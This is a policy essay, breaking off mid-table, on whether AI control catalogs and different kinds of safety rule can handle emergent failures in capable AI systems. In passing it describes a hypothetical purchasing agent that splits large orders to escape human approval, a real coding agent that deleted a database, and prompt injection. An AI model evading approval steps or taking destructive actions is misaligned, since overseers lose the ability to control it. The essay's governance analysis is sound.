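# Can Control Checklists Address Emergent Failures in Capable AI Systems?

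## Control checklists, emergent failures and the four kinds of safety rule

Safety regulation is the set of binding commands through which governments try to keep hazardous activities from harming workers, customers and the public. A regulator can require specific precautions, such as fitting a certain kind of valve or restricting who may log in to a computer. It can set a result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and let the company choose the method. It can also order the company to find the dangers in its own operations and manage them under a written plan. Governments have long applied all of these approaches to industries such as food, chemicals and oil, and now face the same choice for artificial intelligence (AI).

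AI makes the choice harder because capable systems can fail in ways that nobody wrote down beforehand. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming each behaviour, and often release them into "open-ended domains". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of researchers, defines these as settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the assessment, adds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. A checklist of precautions starts from known dangers. Can such a list, however long, protect people from a failure that nobody has listed? Do rules that require certain results, or that make companies search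 for their own risks, do any better?

Officials are already making this choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards for government computing, is drawing up lists of security measures for AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, covers chatbot-style assistants, predictive systems, AI agents working singly or in groups, and model developers. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different kind of rule. *Regulatory Markets*, a paper on AI governance, classes almost all AI regulation in the West as the type that makes firms evaluate and manage their own risks. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum support this approach, and in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) they call fixed regulatory barriers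 for AI unrealistic.

### Controls and control catalogs

A control is a specific measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. The term comes from computer security, where NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines security controls as "safeguards or countermeasures employed within a system or an organization". NIST's online glossary gives a broader definition, under *security control and privacy control*, that includes policies, procedures and organisational structures. Software permissions, training courses and review committees are all controls. AI researchers also use "control" to mean people's ability to steer or stop a system, as in "loss of control".

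A control catalog, or control checklist, is a list of controls against which an assessor checks an organisation or a system. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, published by the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen or extend a basic control) in NIST's general catalog. They are grouped into 20 families, from access control to supply chains. An organisation applies only the controls that its risks and legal duties call for, often starting from a ready-made selection called a baseline. An overlay then adapts the selection to a particular technology or use. The controls are mandatory for US federal information systems, except national security systems, and voluntary for private firms.

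Some items written for AI show what a control looks like in practice:

- "Least privilege" appears in the draft overlay for predictive AI that NIST (2026) circulated for a workshop. The organisation works out the minimum access rights that users, services, models and data pipelines need for their tasks, and grants no more.
- "Require human approval before executing high-impact actions" comes from a framework for AI agents by Singapore's government technology agency and a university partner, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe.
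- "Log all LLM inputs and outputs for regular review" comes from the same framework. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system that processes and produces text.

Khoo and colleagues grade logging as a "cardinal" control, which every system needs, and human approval as a "standard" one, which teams should adopt or adapt. NIST's items often contain blanks in which the organisation enters its own values, such as how frequently it will repeat a review. A catalog can therefore leave much to judgment, even though the assessor marks each item as met or unmet.

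### Four kinds of rule

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* provides a clear vocabulary for comparing rules. It is a chapter of a 2018 study that a committee of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, prepared for the federal pipeline safety agency. The committee sorted legal commands along two dimensions.

One dimension separates means from ends. A means-based rule requires a company to take or avoid an action, while an ends-based rule requires it to reach or avoid a result.

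The other dimension separates micro from macro. A micro-level rule targets one contributor to a problem or one failure pathway (a chain of causes that leads to a harm). A macro-level rule directs the company's attention to the ultimate problem. The National Academies illustrate the contrast with two sets of American car rules. Hundreds of micro-level safety standards deal separately with lighting, braking, stability and other features that affect crashes. The agency that issues those standards also sets macro-level fuel economy rules, which specify an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the manufacturer decide what to do about weight, engines and aerodynamics.

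Crossing the two dimensions gives four cells. The examples in the table are the committee's own, lightly reworded.

| | Means: take an action | Ends: reach or avoid a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro: one failure pathway** | Micro-means, or prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve | Micro-ends, or performance standard: keep sulfur dioxide emissions within a set limit |
| **Macro: the whole problem** | Macro-means, or management-based rule: analyse threats and risks, and run a safety management programme | Macro-ends, or general duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

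A prescriptive rule orders a specific action or design feature. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own hazards, make a plan to control them, carry it out and revise it. A familiar example from food safety law is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), in which firms find their own hazards and set limits at the steps that control them.

"Outcome-based rule" is a convenient name for any rule in the right-hand column, although the National Academies use it only for the macro-ends cell. Some of these rules set a measurable limit. Others impose a broad duty to avoid harm, which authorities or courts enforce through penalties and liability after something has gone wrong. Such a duty can still change behaviour in advance. In the committee's example, the prospect of paying for an injury can lead maintenance staff to put a small sign on a wet floor, the same precaution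 a detailed rule would have required. Being measurable does not make a rule micro-level, since the fuel economy target is a number set at the macro level.

In practice, the regulations for one industry can include hundreds of commands from different cells, and a single command can combine two types, as when a rule requires protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end). The scheme covers only binding commands. A voluntary catalog falls outside it until a law makes the items compulsory, and each item then belongs in the cell that fits its wording.

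The committee devised its awkward terms because the everyday ones are misleading. Management-based rules prescribe a good deal, even though regulators often contrast them with "prescriptive" rules. As the National Academies put it, management-based rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves." A company that must carry out a hazard analysis cannot substitute another activity it considers more useful, but it can choose which technologies and working practices to adopt as a result.

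"Performance-based" causes more trouble because people use it for two kinds of rule. The committee's map of common labels places the term in both the micro-ends cell, where it describes rules such as an emissions limit, and the macro-means cell, where it describes an order to run a safety management system. The second kind of rule sets no level of performance, so a firm could comply fully while its accident rate stayed the same. Coglianese, who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, call this usage mislabelling in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. A claim that performance-based rules work better than prescriptive ones therefore means little until the speaker explains which kind they mean. The labels also carry approval and disapproval, since "performance-based" sounds modern and "prescriptive" sounds rigid.

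The metaphors in the AI debate need similar care. The guardrail that Coglianese and Crum reject is a prescriptive rule, and the leash they recommend is management-based regulation with human oversight. The committee adapted its table from earlier work by Coglianese, so the classification and the case for leashes share an author. That is no reason to distrust the classification, since it doesn't favour any type of rule and a reader can accept it without accepting the case for leashes.

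### Lists of controls and lists of hazards

A control catalog is a list of things to do, and it can be incomplete in different ways from a list of hazards. Critics of checklists often object that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an AI system, but strictly speaking, that is an objection to a list of hazards.

The Singaporean framework separates risks from controls. Khoo and colleagues first compile a register of risks, such as the unintended deletion of files or data. Each risk must originate in an element of the system, occur through a recognised type of failure (the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and result in a safety or security harm. They then match controls to the risks. In a worked example, 38 risks apply to a company's hypothetical research assistant, which searches the web. The company scores each risk for impact and likelihood,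 and ten pass its threshold. Those ten lead to 17 controls.

A team won't select a control for a hazard that is missing from its register, but a control it selected for another reason may still stop that hazard. For example, the framework lists human approval of high-impact actions against several risks, including a poorly aligned model and a plan that overlooks safety. Human approval, spending caps and shutdown procedures are general safeguards, meaning that they limit harm whatever its cause. So even though nobody can list every AI failure, a control list may still help against the unlisted ones, depending largely on which controls it contains.

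Listing every hazard guarantees little, because a team may have only a weak control for a hazard it has listed. For example, Khoo and colleagues mention that filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI system reads, may miss new attacks if they were trained on past ones.

Hazard lists also tend to focus on known failures. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, which is a sensible way to keep a register short but excludes failures that nobody has yet seen. They acknowledge that no list of technical controls can credibly claim to neutralise every threat, and they point to risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact.

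Checklists and management duties can overlap, because a catalog can include an item requiring a hazard analysis, as NIST's does. FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment (RA)* reproduces the text of control RA-3, which begins "Conduct a risk assessment" and requires the organisation to identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, record the results, and update them at set intervals or when the system changes significantly. RA-3 is part of all three of FedRAMP's current baselines. In substance, it matches one of the National Academies' examples of a macro-means rule, an order to "engage in threat and risk analysis". NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI also includes threat modelling by developers, and the Singaporean catalog has an item on reviewing logs regularly to detect "emergent issues".

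The approaches also overlap because a firm that has analysed its own hazards will usually turn the findings into a list for its staff. Khoo and colleagues recommend giving developers simple forms or checklists that a central team can audit. In practice, the approaches differ in who searches for the hazards and whether anyone judges how well they searched. An assessor can tick RA-3 on seeing a dated document, but only someone who understands the particular system can judge whether the analysis was good.

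### What makes a failure emergent

An emergent failure is a harmful behaviour that arises from training or from interaction between parts, and that nobody specified or listed beforehand. Some surprising AI mishaps don't meet this definition. An imaginary AI agent that orders stock for a chain of shops can illustrate the difference.

If a programmer confuses kilograms with pounds in the code and the agent orders too much, that is an ordinary bug. The software departs from its specification, and an engineer can find and correct the faulty line. If an outsider plants instructions on a supplier's website and the agent obeys them, that is an attack on the shops. If an employee tells the agent to buy goods for a private fraud, the agent is doing what its user asked, and that is misuse. If the firm knew that such agents sometimes place an order twice when a connection drops but never added a check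 for duplicates, it neglected a known failure.

Now suppose that the cheapest supplier in every training example was also an approved one, and the agent learned to pick the cheapest. In live use, it encounters cheaper suppliers that nobody has approved and buys unsafe goods from them. The failure involves no faulty code, intruder or dishonest user, and the firm's risk register had no entry for it. Interaction can have a similar effect, for example when two purchasing agents that behave acceptably alone drive up a price by reacting to each other.

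This last kind of training failure is called goal misgeneralization. The trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, as the stock agent does when it buys competently from the wrong people. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the developer sets an objective that only roughly matches the real aim. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, stresses that misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct.

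The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the imaginary cases suggest. An attacker may exploit a weakness that emerged in training, which puts one incident in two categories. Whether a failure counts as listed also depends on how specific the list is. The Singaporean register contains the entry "insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour", which in a sense covers nearly every emergent failure. But it does not specify what behaviour an assessor should look for, and recording only that a system might misbehave hardly counts as foreseeing a particular failure.

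A failure's category can also change over time. In 2025 a coding tool from the company Replit wiped a software firm's database. Khoo and colleagues cite the case, and their register now has a separate entry for the unintended deletion of data. A company that lets a coding agent delete production data today, with no safeguard, is ignoring a known danger, and a checklist is an obvious remedy. Anyone assessing checklists will underrate them by counting neglected failures as emergent, and overrate them by treating every emergent failure as foreseeable in hindsight.

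### Kinds of evidence

The most direct test would place similar AI developers under different kinds of rule and count the harms. Even this would be difficult for the worst outcomes. Coglianese and Menzies point out in The Regulatory Review that it is hard to assess how well a rule prevents catastrophes when they are already rare. The available evidence is more indirect.

Regulatory theory gives reasons why a kind of rule should suit some conditions and not others, but it doesn't measure how well the rule works. The texts of AI control catalogs show what the items require, but not whether organisations comply or whether compliance helps. Laboratory experiments on AI models can establish that an unlisted failure is possible and sometimes how it arises, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Studies of measurement address the narrower question of whether a regulator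 could set a limit on such failures and tell when a company had exceeded it.

The evidence on real organisations comes from other fields. Trials and audits in surgery and information security can isolate the effect of a checklist, though mostly for dangers that practitioners already understood. Inspection, infection and incident data from food firms and chemical plants can show whether harm fell after management duties were introduced. However, other things changed in those industries at the same time, and the findings may not apply to AI models. Inquiries into accidents on oil platforms, in aircraft and in buildings trace in detail how disasters happened despite the rules, but investigators rarely study the days when the same rules worked. AI laws now in force are closest to the subject and show which kinds of rule legislators have combined and how companies respond, but most are too recent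 to show much about safety.

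## What regulatory theory predicts about each kind of rule

The four-cell scheme classifies rules but does not show how to choose between them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) addressed that choice in *Management-Based Regulation*, asking when a government does better to make firms plan for safety than to tell them what to install or what result to reach. Their answer depends on what a regulator can find out cheaply.

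### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's work into three stages: planning, acting and output. Outputs include side effects such as pollution and injuries as well as the goods the organisation sells. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage, a prescriptive rule (which they call "technology-based") at the acting stage, and a performance standard at the output stage. A management-based rule may require the plan to cover monitoring and staff training, in addition to hazards and measures against them.

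If regulators could easily get all the information they needed, the choice between kinds of rule would hardly matter. A government could list required technologies in full detail and update the list as technology changed, charge firms the right price for each harm, or accurately judge every firm's plan. But real regulators have limited staff and knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms usually know more than the government about how to prevent harm in their own operations, but have too little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit or to share it.

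They then compare the rules on two conditions. The first is how much it costs the regulator to measure the harm, or something closely tied to it. For example, a regulator can measure carbon dioxide emissions without a detector if it can calculate them from a firm's inputs. The second is how similar the regulated firms are, across the sector and over time. A sector counts as homogeneous only if most firms run similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable.

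| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

When measurement is cheap, a performance standard usually beats a prescriptive rule, because each firm can find its own cheapest way to comply. When measurement is expensive but firms are alike, the regulator can work out one good method and require every firm to use it. The bottom right cell is the hardest case, because the regulator can't tell whether a firm has kept within a limit and no single method suits every firm. Management-based rules are the candidate here, because the regulator may still know enough to say what a serious plan should contain.

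Coglianese and Lazer present this as a general tendency. They allow that required management practices may sometimes outperform the available technology even in a uniform industry. They also note that a regulator can analyze parts of a problem separately. It might set a limit for the one hazard it can measure and require planning for the rest.

### The difficulty of judging a plan

The article closes by warning that the conditions that prevent a regulator from using the other kinds of rule also make it hard to say what good management is. If the regulator can't measure harm, it can't judge a plan by how much it reduces harm, and if every firm is different, it has no standard plan to compare it with.

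This matters because firms often have reasons to plan badly. Coglianese and Lazer explain why with a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it will plan only if E(M) is greater than C, and it will carry out the plan only if M is positive. If both hold, no rule is needed. If the firm expects planning to lose money but carrying out the plan would be profitable, an order to plan is enough. If carrying out the plan would lose money, the regulator must also enforce the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably the one in which the firm wants neither to plan nor to act, so the regulator has to enforce both.

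Their figures show how a badly designed rule can discourage a firm from looking for hazards. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If the firm also sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make it pay $2 million for it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to look.

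An AI developer is in a similar position if a test might reveal behaviour that would delay a profitable release. If it must fix known hazards but has no duty to search for them, it has a reason not to look. If it does look, it has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hidden hazards a firm has the expertise to uncover are often the ones it can most easily conceal.

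The results then depend heavily on how the regulator designs the planning duty, including how specific it is. A Massachusetts scheme on toxic chemicals requires firms to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal rule on chemical accidents is far more detailed and lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Vague wording makes it difficult for inspectors to treat firms consistently and gives a friendly inspector room to excuse a poor plan. Very specific wording removes the flexibility that justified a management-based rule and brings the rule close to a checklist.

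The regulator must also decide when to read the plan. It can require firms to get approval in advance, keep a copy on file, or look at the plan only during an inspection or after an accident. Advance approval helps when nobody can define an acceptable plan beforehand, or when firms are likely to treat planning as a formality, but it takes a lot of staff time. Private auditors can do some of this work, but they have an incentive to go easy on the clients who pay them, so the regulator ends up supervising both the firm and its auditor.

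### General-purpose AI in the hardest cell

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) puts general-purpose AI in the bottom right cell of the table. It compares the large models behind chatbots to a Swiss army knife whose owners keep finding new uses for it. The models vary in design, training and use, and each use brings its own problems. To prescribe how to build a safe model, a regulator would have to foresee these variations and problems, but even the companies that build the models are often surprised by what their models can do.

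A model can also satisfy its training objective in an unwanted way. In their article on leashes, Coglianese and Crum describe a system for reading chest X-rays that relies on the timestamps in the corners of the images instead of the patient's anatomy. They also imagine a law that bans developers from using race as a variable. The ban would cover only the pathway lawmakers had thought of, so a model could still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race.

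Coglianese and Crum object less to performance standards than to prescriptive rules. If a restaurant uses a general-purpose model only to take orders, a regulator could define good performance and test for it. That standard becomes inadequate once customers start asking the same model about life-threatening allergies. Performance standards require a regulator to specify the problem and test for compliance, and firms may learn to score well on the tests without reducing the harm. They conclude that performance standards may be as infeasible as prescriptive rules in many or most cases.

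Legal liability, which corresponds to the general duty in the four-cell scheme, does not require anyone to predict the failure. But it applies only after someone is harmed, and a court may struggle to decide whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the developer, the deployer or the user caused it. The remaining option is management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Crum call "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" for such varied technology.

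This argument by elimination gives reasons to doubt the alternatives, but the remaining kind of rule may still work badly. Coglianese and Crum rely on experience in other industries to show that planning duties reduce harm, but experience with known hazards may not apply to failures that nobody has described.

Their case against prescriptive rules is mainly against rules that tell developers how to design and train their algorithms. Most controls in an AI catalog do not do this. An organisation can restrict an agent's access rights or log its outputs without knowing how the model works, and the same control can suit many different models. So the variety of AI, though a strong reason not to prescribe model designs, is a much weaker reason not to prescribe precautions around the model.

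### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place legal requirements on a spectrum from specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, to broad principles, such as driving at a reasonable speed. They recommend that regulation of frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones) start near the principles end, with duties such as keeping systems "safe and secure", and become more specific as good practice emerges.

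A general duty to be safe and secure would, on its own, work much like liability. Schuett and colleagues add oversight that brings it closer to management-based regulation. Before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need powers to obtain information and correct bad practice, and the expertise to use them.

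The recommendation rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if one or more of them is open to challenge. Two years later, they have held up unevenly:

- *Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly.* This still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems working in settings too varied for developers to test every use.
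- *Many safety practices are immature.* This holds for frontier AI as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk management there as comparatively limited. It is less true of precautions around AI agents, since the Singaporean framework and NIST's drafts already contain specific controls on access, logging and human approval.
- *Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* They remain so for work that requires access to a model's training and internal workings. But a government agency and its university partner wrote the Singaporean controls, so outsiders can contribute a good deal on deployment.
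- *Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.* The reasons for this have not gone away. Developers compete to release products, and other people bear part of the harm if a product fails.
- *Regulators lack expertise and information.* NIST's work on AI controls shows that some government expertise exists. However, NIST's catalog is voluntary for private firms, and writing one gives an agency no view of a developer's unpublished test results.
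- *Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.* This is the least secure of the seven.
- *Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three that Schuett and colleagues name, still make the strongest public models and can afford lawyers and safety staff. A small firm that builds products on those models may find a vague duty much harder to handle.

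Schuett and colleagues think it is significantly easier to assess a safety practice than to specify one, an assumption that conflicts with Coglianese and Lazer's warning. They suggest that regulators consult independent experts when they lack the knowledge themselves. The assumption is plausible for errors in what a developer has written, since a reviewer may spot a flawed test without being able to design a better one. For emergent failures, however, the flaw in a safety case is likely to be an omission. A reviewer can notice a missing pathway only by thinking of it, which takes the same foresight as writing the list, so assessment may still be too hard even if it is easier than specification.

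Schuett and colleagues mention nuclear power as a field that moved in the opposite direction, from rules to principles. American regulators began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s onwards, partly because the rules had failed to prevent major accidents. But nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry because the technology had come out of the military, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry.

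### A handful of developers instead of thousands of plants

Coglianese and Lazer developed their theory with large industries in mind. One of their examples, the American workplace rule on hazardous chemicals, covers more than 25,000 facilities. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a few companies, so the theory applies differently in several ways.

An AI regulator could review and approve every safety case before a release. Coglianese and Lazer explain that American regulators had too few staff to review fish processors' safety plans until after the fact, while their better-funded Canadian counterparts could require approval first. Schuett and colleagues even suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Regulators on site would still need expertise, however. American meat inspectors were present in every plant but could check only whether staff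 followed a safety plan, not whether the plan was sound.

The small number of leading developers also weakens part of the case for management-based rules. These developers build broadly similar models and face many of the same problems, so they probably resemble one another more than a juice factory resembles a slaughterhouse. The sector still fails the test of homogeneity because its technology changes quickly. A rule on how to train models might be out of date within a year. A uniform prescriptive rule could suit every developer on matters that change more slowly, such as who may enter the building where a company keeps its computers.

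A small sector has disadvantages for the regulator too. A regulator overseeing thousands of plants can compare firms, notice unusual numbers of incidents, and learn what works, but one overseeing five or six developers has little to compare. Officials who work with the same few companies every day may come to share their views, a danger that Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor with only a few possible clients also has more to lose by offending one of them.

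Few companies develop the models, but many hospitals, banks and shops use them in very different ways, and no regulator could approve all their plans in advance. These users are much more like the industries that Coglianese and Lazer studied than the developers are, except that many of them know little about the technology. The theory depends on the firm knowing its own operations best, and a shop that knows its stock and customers may still know less than the regulator about how an AI agent fails. Schuett and colleagues would limit the heavy oversight to frontier developers.

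### The argument against checklists, premise by premise

The theory supplies most of the material for an argument against relying on control checklists for capable AI, but none of these authors sets it out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Each control on a list counters a failure pathway that its author had in mind.
2. Capable AI systems also fail through pathways that nobody has listed.
3. Controls written for listed pathways do not stop failures through unlisted ones.
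4. The unlisted pathways account for a substantial share of the harm.
5. Another kind of rule would prevent more of that harm.

If the first four claims are true, an organisation can complete every item on its checklist and still face substantial risk. The fifth claim is necessary because a gap in one kind of rule is no reason to switch to another kind with the same gap.

The second premise has the strongest theoretical support, since Coglianese and Crum describe both developers and regulators as unable to anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. The fourth is an empirical claim, and neither they nor Schuett and colleagues offer a figure for it. A good checklist would be an excellent policy if unlisted pathways caused 1% of the harm, but a poor one if they caused half.

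The fifth premise depends on who lacks the knowledge. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, a later chapter of their 2018 study, says that management-based rules may be desirable when the sources of risk are complex and unknown to the regulator. In a chemical plant, the technician who looks after a faulty valve may know well a risk that the regulator doesn't, and a duty to plan can put that knowledge to use. An emergent AI failure is unknown to the developer as well. Coglianese and Lazer's main reason for trusting the firm's own analysis is that the firm knows more, but here it may know no more than anyone else.

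The developer can still find failures more easily than the regulator can, because it has the model, the training records and staff who can run tests. A planning duty can make it spend money on a search that it would otherwise have skipped. This helps with emergent failures to the extent that testing and monitoring find them early enough to act. A hazard analysis that the developer never updates has the same weakness as a fixed list written by a regulator.

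Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation is valuable precisely when harms are hidden or poorly defined, because it makes firms look for them. Their example is a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing in the dark. But a pedestrian on a dark road is an obvious hazard, so the example shows how a planning duty might catch a neglected failure. It doesn't show whether such a duty would catch an emergent one.

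### General safeguards and how they can fail

The main objection to the argument concerns its first and third premises. General safeguards, such as spending caps and shutdown procedures, can be specified without predicting how a failure will happen. A regulator could therefore require a short list of them without having to list every possible failure.

A safeguard that works for many causes may cover only one kind of harm. For example, a spending cap would not have stopped the imaginary stock agent from buying unsafe goods from unapproved suppliers, because the agent was saving money.

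An emergent failure may also make the safeguard ineffective. Suppose the company requires human approval for large orders, and the agent has learned in training that small orders go through faster. It might split large purchases into small ones, so the manager would never see a request. If the manager does see one but relies on the agent's summary of the supplier, approval may not help much either.

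A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. The numbers are invented for illustration, and do not estimate the risk of any real system. Let the expected harm with no controls at all be 1. Then let u be the share that comes from unlisted pathways, e the fraction of the harm from listed pathways that the listed controls prevent, and b the share of the remaining harm that gets past the general safeguards. The remaining risk is

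R = b[u + (1 − u)(1 − e)]

Suppose u is 0.2, e is 0.9, and there are no general safeguards, so b is 1. The listed pathways leave 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the unlisted ones leave 0.20, for a total of 0.28. The table compares some ways of reducing this total.

| Change | u | e | b | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Make the listed controls perfect | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
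| Find half the unlisted risk and control it as well as the rest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Add general safeguards that stop half the remaining harm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Without general safeguards, improving the listed controls cannot bring the risk below u. In this example, general safeguards would need to stop only about 29% of the remaining harm to do as much good as perfecting every listed control. Searching for unlisted hazards, which a management-based rule is meant to prompt, also does about as much good as perfecting the listed controls.

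The ranking depends on u. With e still at 0.9, perfecting the listed controls reduces harm more than adding general safeguards that halve the remaining harm, if unlisted pathways account for less than about 9% of the total. At a u of 0.02, for example, perfect listed controls leave 0.02, and the general safeguards leave about 0.06. Anyone who thinks most AI accidents will have familiar causes therefore has good reason to work on the checklist first.

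The formula assumes that general safeguards work equally well against harm from every source. This independence assumption fails if whatever causes the harm also weakens the safeguard. In the agent that splits its orders, for example, one learned habit both produces the bad purchases and avoids the approval step. If the safeguards stop half the harm from listed pathways and none from unlisted ones, the remaining risk is 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.08) = 0.24, so they remove 0.04 instead of 0.14.

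Independence is more plausible for a safeguard that the AI system can't influence, such as a payment limit that the company's bank enforces, than for one that relies on the system's own reports. Independence also fails if the same overworked manager carries out a listed check and serves as the general safeguard, because one lapse of attention defeats both. An assessor who still assumes independence will overestimate the protection.

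### What prescriptive rules do well

Prescriptive rules have advantages even when regulators can't foresee every failure. Schuett and colleagues say they give firms more certainty and cost less to enforce. A company can tell in advance whether it complies, and an inspector can check a fact instead of weighing an argument. These advantages matter most to organisations that could never write a convincing safety case. A shop that installs an AI agent can follow an instruction to limit the agent's access rights, even if none of its staff could analyse how the agent might misbehave.

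Such rules also set a minimum that reluctant firms must meet. Coglianese and Lazer expect some companies under a planning duty to spend as little as possible on analysis and to write the plan that costs them least. A regulator who objects must then show that the analysis was inadequate, which is difficult for the reasons given above. A rule that requires firms to keep logs leaves much less to argue about. Coglianese and Lazer suggest adding more specific requirements to management-based rules, because firms find specific requirements harder to evade.

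Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether bad incentives are a reason to prefer rules or principles, because a firm that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example of gaming the rules. In the four-cell scheme, an emissions limit is a performance standard, so the case shows that firms can game a measured result as well as a required action.

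They would favour a more rules-heavy approach if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could specify them, if people outside the frontier companies could devise measures just as well, and if legal certainty were a main policy aim. They did not think these conditions held for frontier AI in 2024, although they accepted that regulators could already specify what information developers must report. Individual controls can meet the conditions more easily than AI safety as a whole. Access limits and logging nearly meet them now, while methods of training a model to have the right goals do not.

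Coglianese and Crum also accept some prescriptive rules. For example, they say a regulation might require a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions on self-harm. They would still require the developer to run a risk management system and use it to keep looking for other problems. The National Academies likewise found that regulators tend to combine required management systems with rules aimed at particular sources of risk. The prescriptive rules protect people from known dangers even when a firm's own analysis is poor. However, a firm may assume that following these rules is all it has to do, and stop looking for other hazards once it complies.

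## What AI control catalogs contain and what they leave out

The argument against checklists starts from the premise that each control counters a failure pathway its author had in mind. Reading the catalogs is the simplest way to test that premise. Four cover most of the range: one from a national standards agency, one from an industry association, an international management standard, and a framework written for AI agents.

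### Four catalogs

NIST's overlays for AI are the most official of the four and the least finished. In October 2026 the newest text on NIST's project page was still the January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast outcomes such as when a machine will break down or which job applicant will do well. The outline contains 11 sample controls and proposes 48 more. Typical items are "Prevent Exfiltration", which is meant to stop data leaving the organisation, and "Fail-Safe Procedures". NIST has put the volume on AI agents last in the series, which it expects to complete in 2027.

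NIST selects these items by starting from attacks, so this process can't add a control to the overlay for a failure that has no attacker. NIST's staff match the attacks in the agency's published taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in the general catalog. They then identify the controls that an organisation should already have and tailor the selection to each use. The proposed format includes a line for the code of the attack that each control addresses.

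The largest of the four is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a framework for "secure and trustworthy AI", with 247 control objectives in 18 domains. One typical objective requires independent audits at least once a year, and another requires protection against prompt injection. Only 13 of the objectives are in the model security domain, which covers threats such as poisoned models and stolen model weights. Much of the rest is ordinary computer security. In Bregkou's comparison of the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, 97 of the 247 objectives cover matters such as buildings, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to older standards.

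Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in its Annex A. These include controls on AI policies and impact assessments, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a study from an AI auditing company. Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with annual checks. Dhiman stresses that the certificate applies to the organisation's processes and not to a particular AI system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly observes that governance in finance exists at the level of the institution, which leaves open how reliably any one agent works.

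Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is the only one of the four written specifically for agents, and it covers safety as well as security. The draft register by Khoo and colleagues contains 46 risks and numbers its controls up to 88. One control is to put markers around untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. Another is to let an agent only propose a purchase and have a separate program carry it out. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. Singapore also has a broader Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes its four dimensions, which include limiting risks at the outset and making people accountable.

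### What the items do

The table sorts some items from three of the catalogs by how they would reduce harm.

| Catalog | Blocks a named pathway | Limits harm whatever the cause | Requires a search for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline | Detect denial-of-service attacks | Least privilege; fail-safe procedures | Threat modelling; analysis of the impact of changes |
| CSA's matrix | Protect against prompt injection | Test the plan for responding to AI incidents | Carry out independent assessments when new risks emerge |
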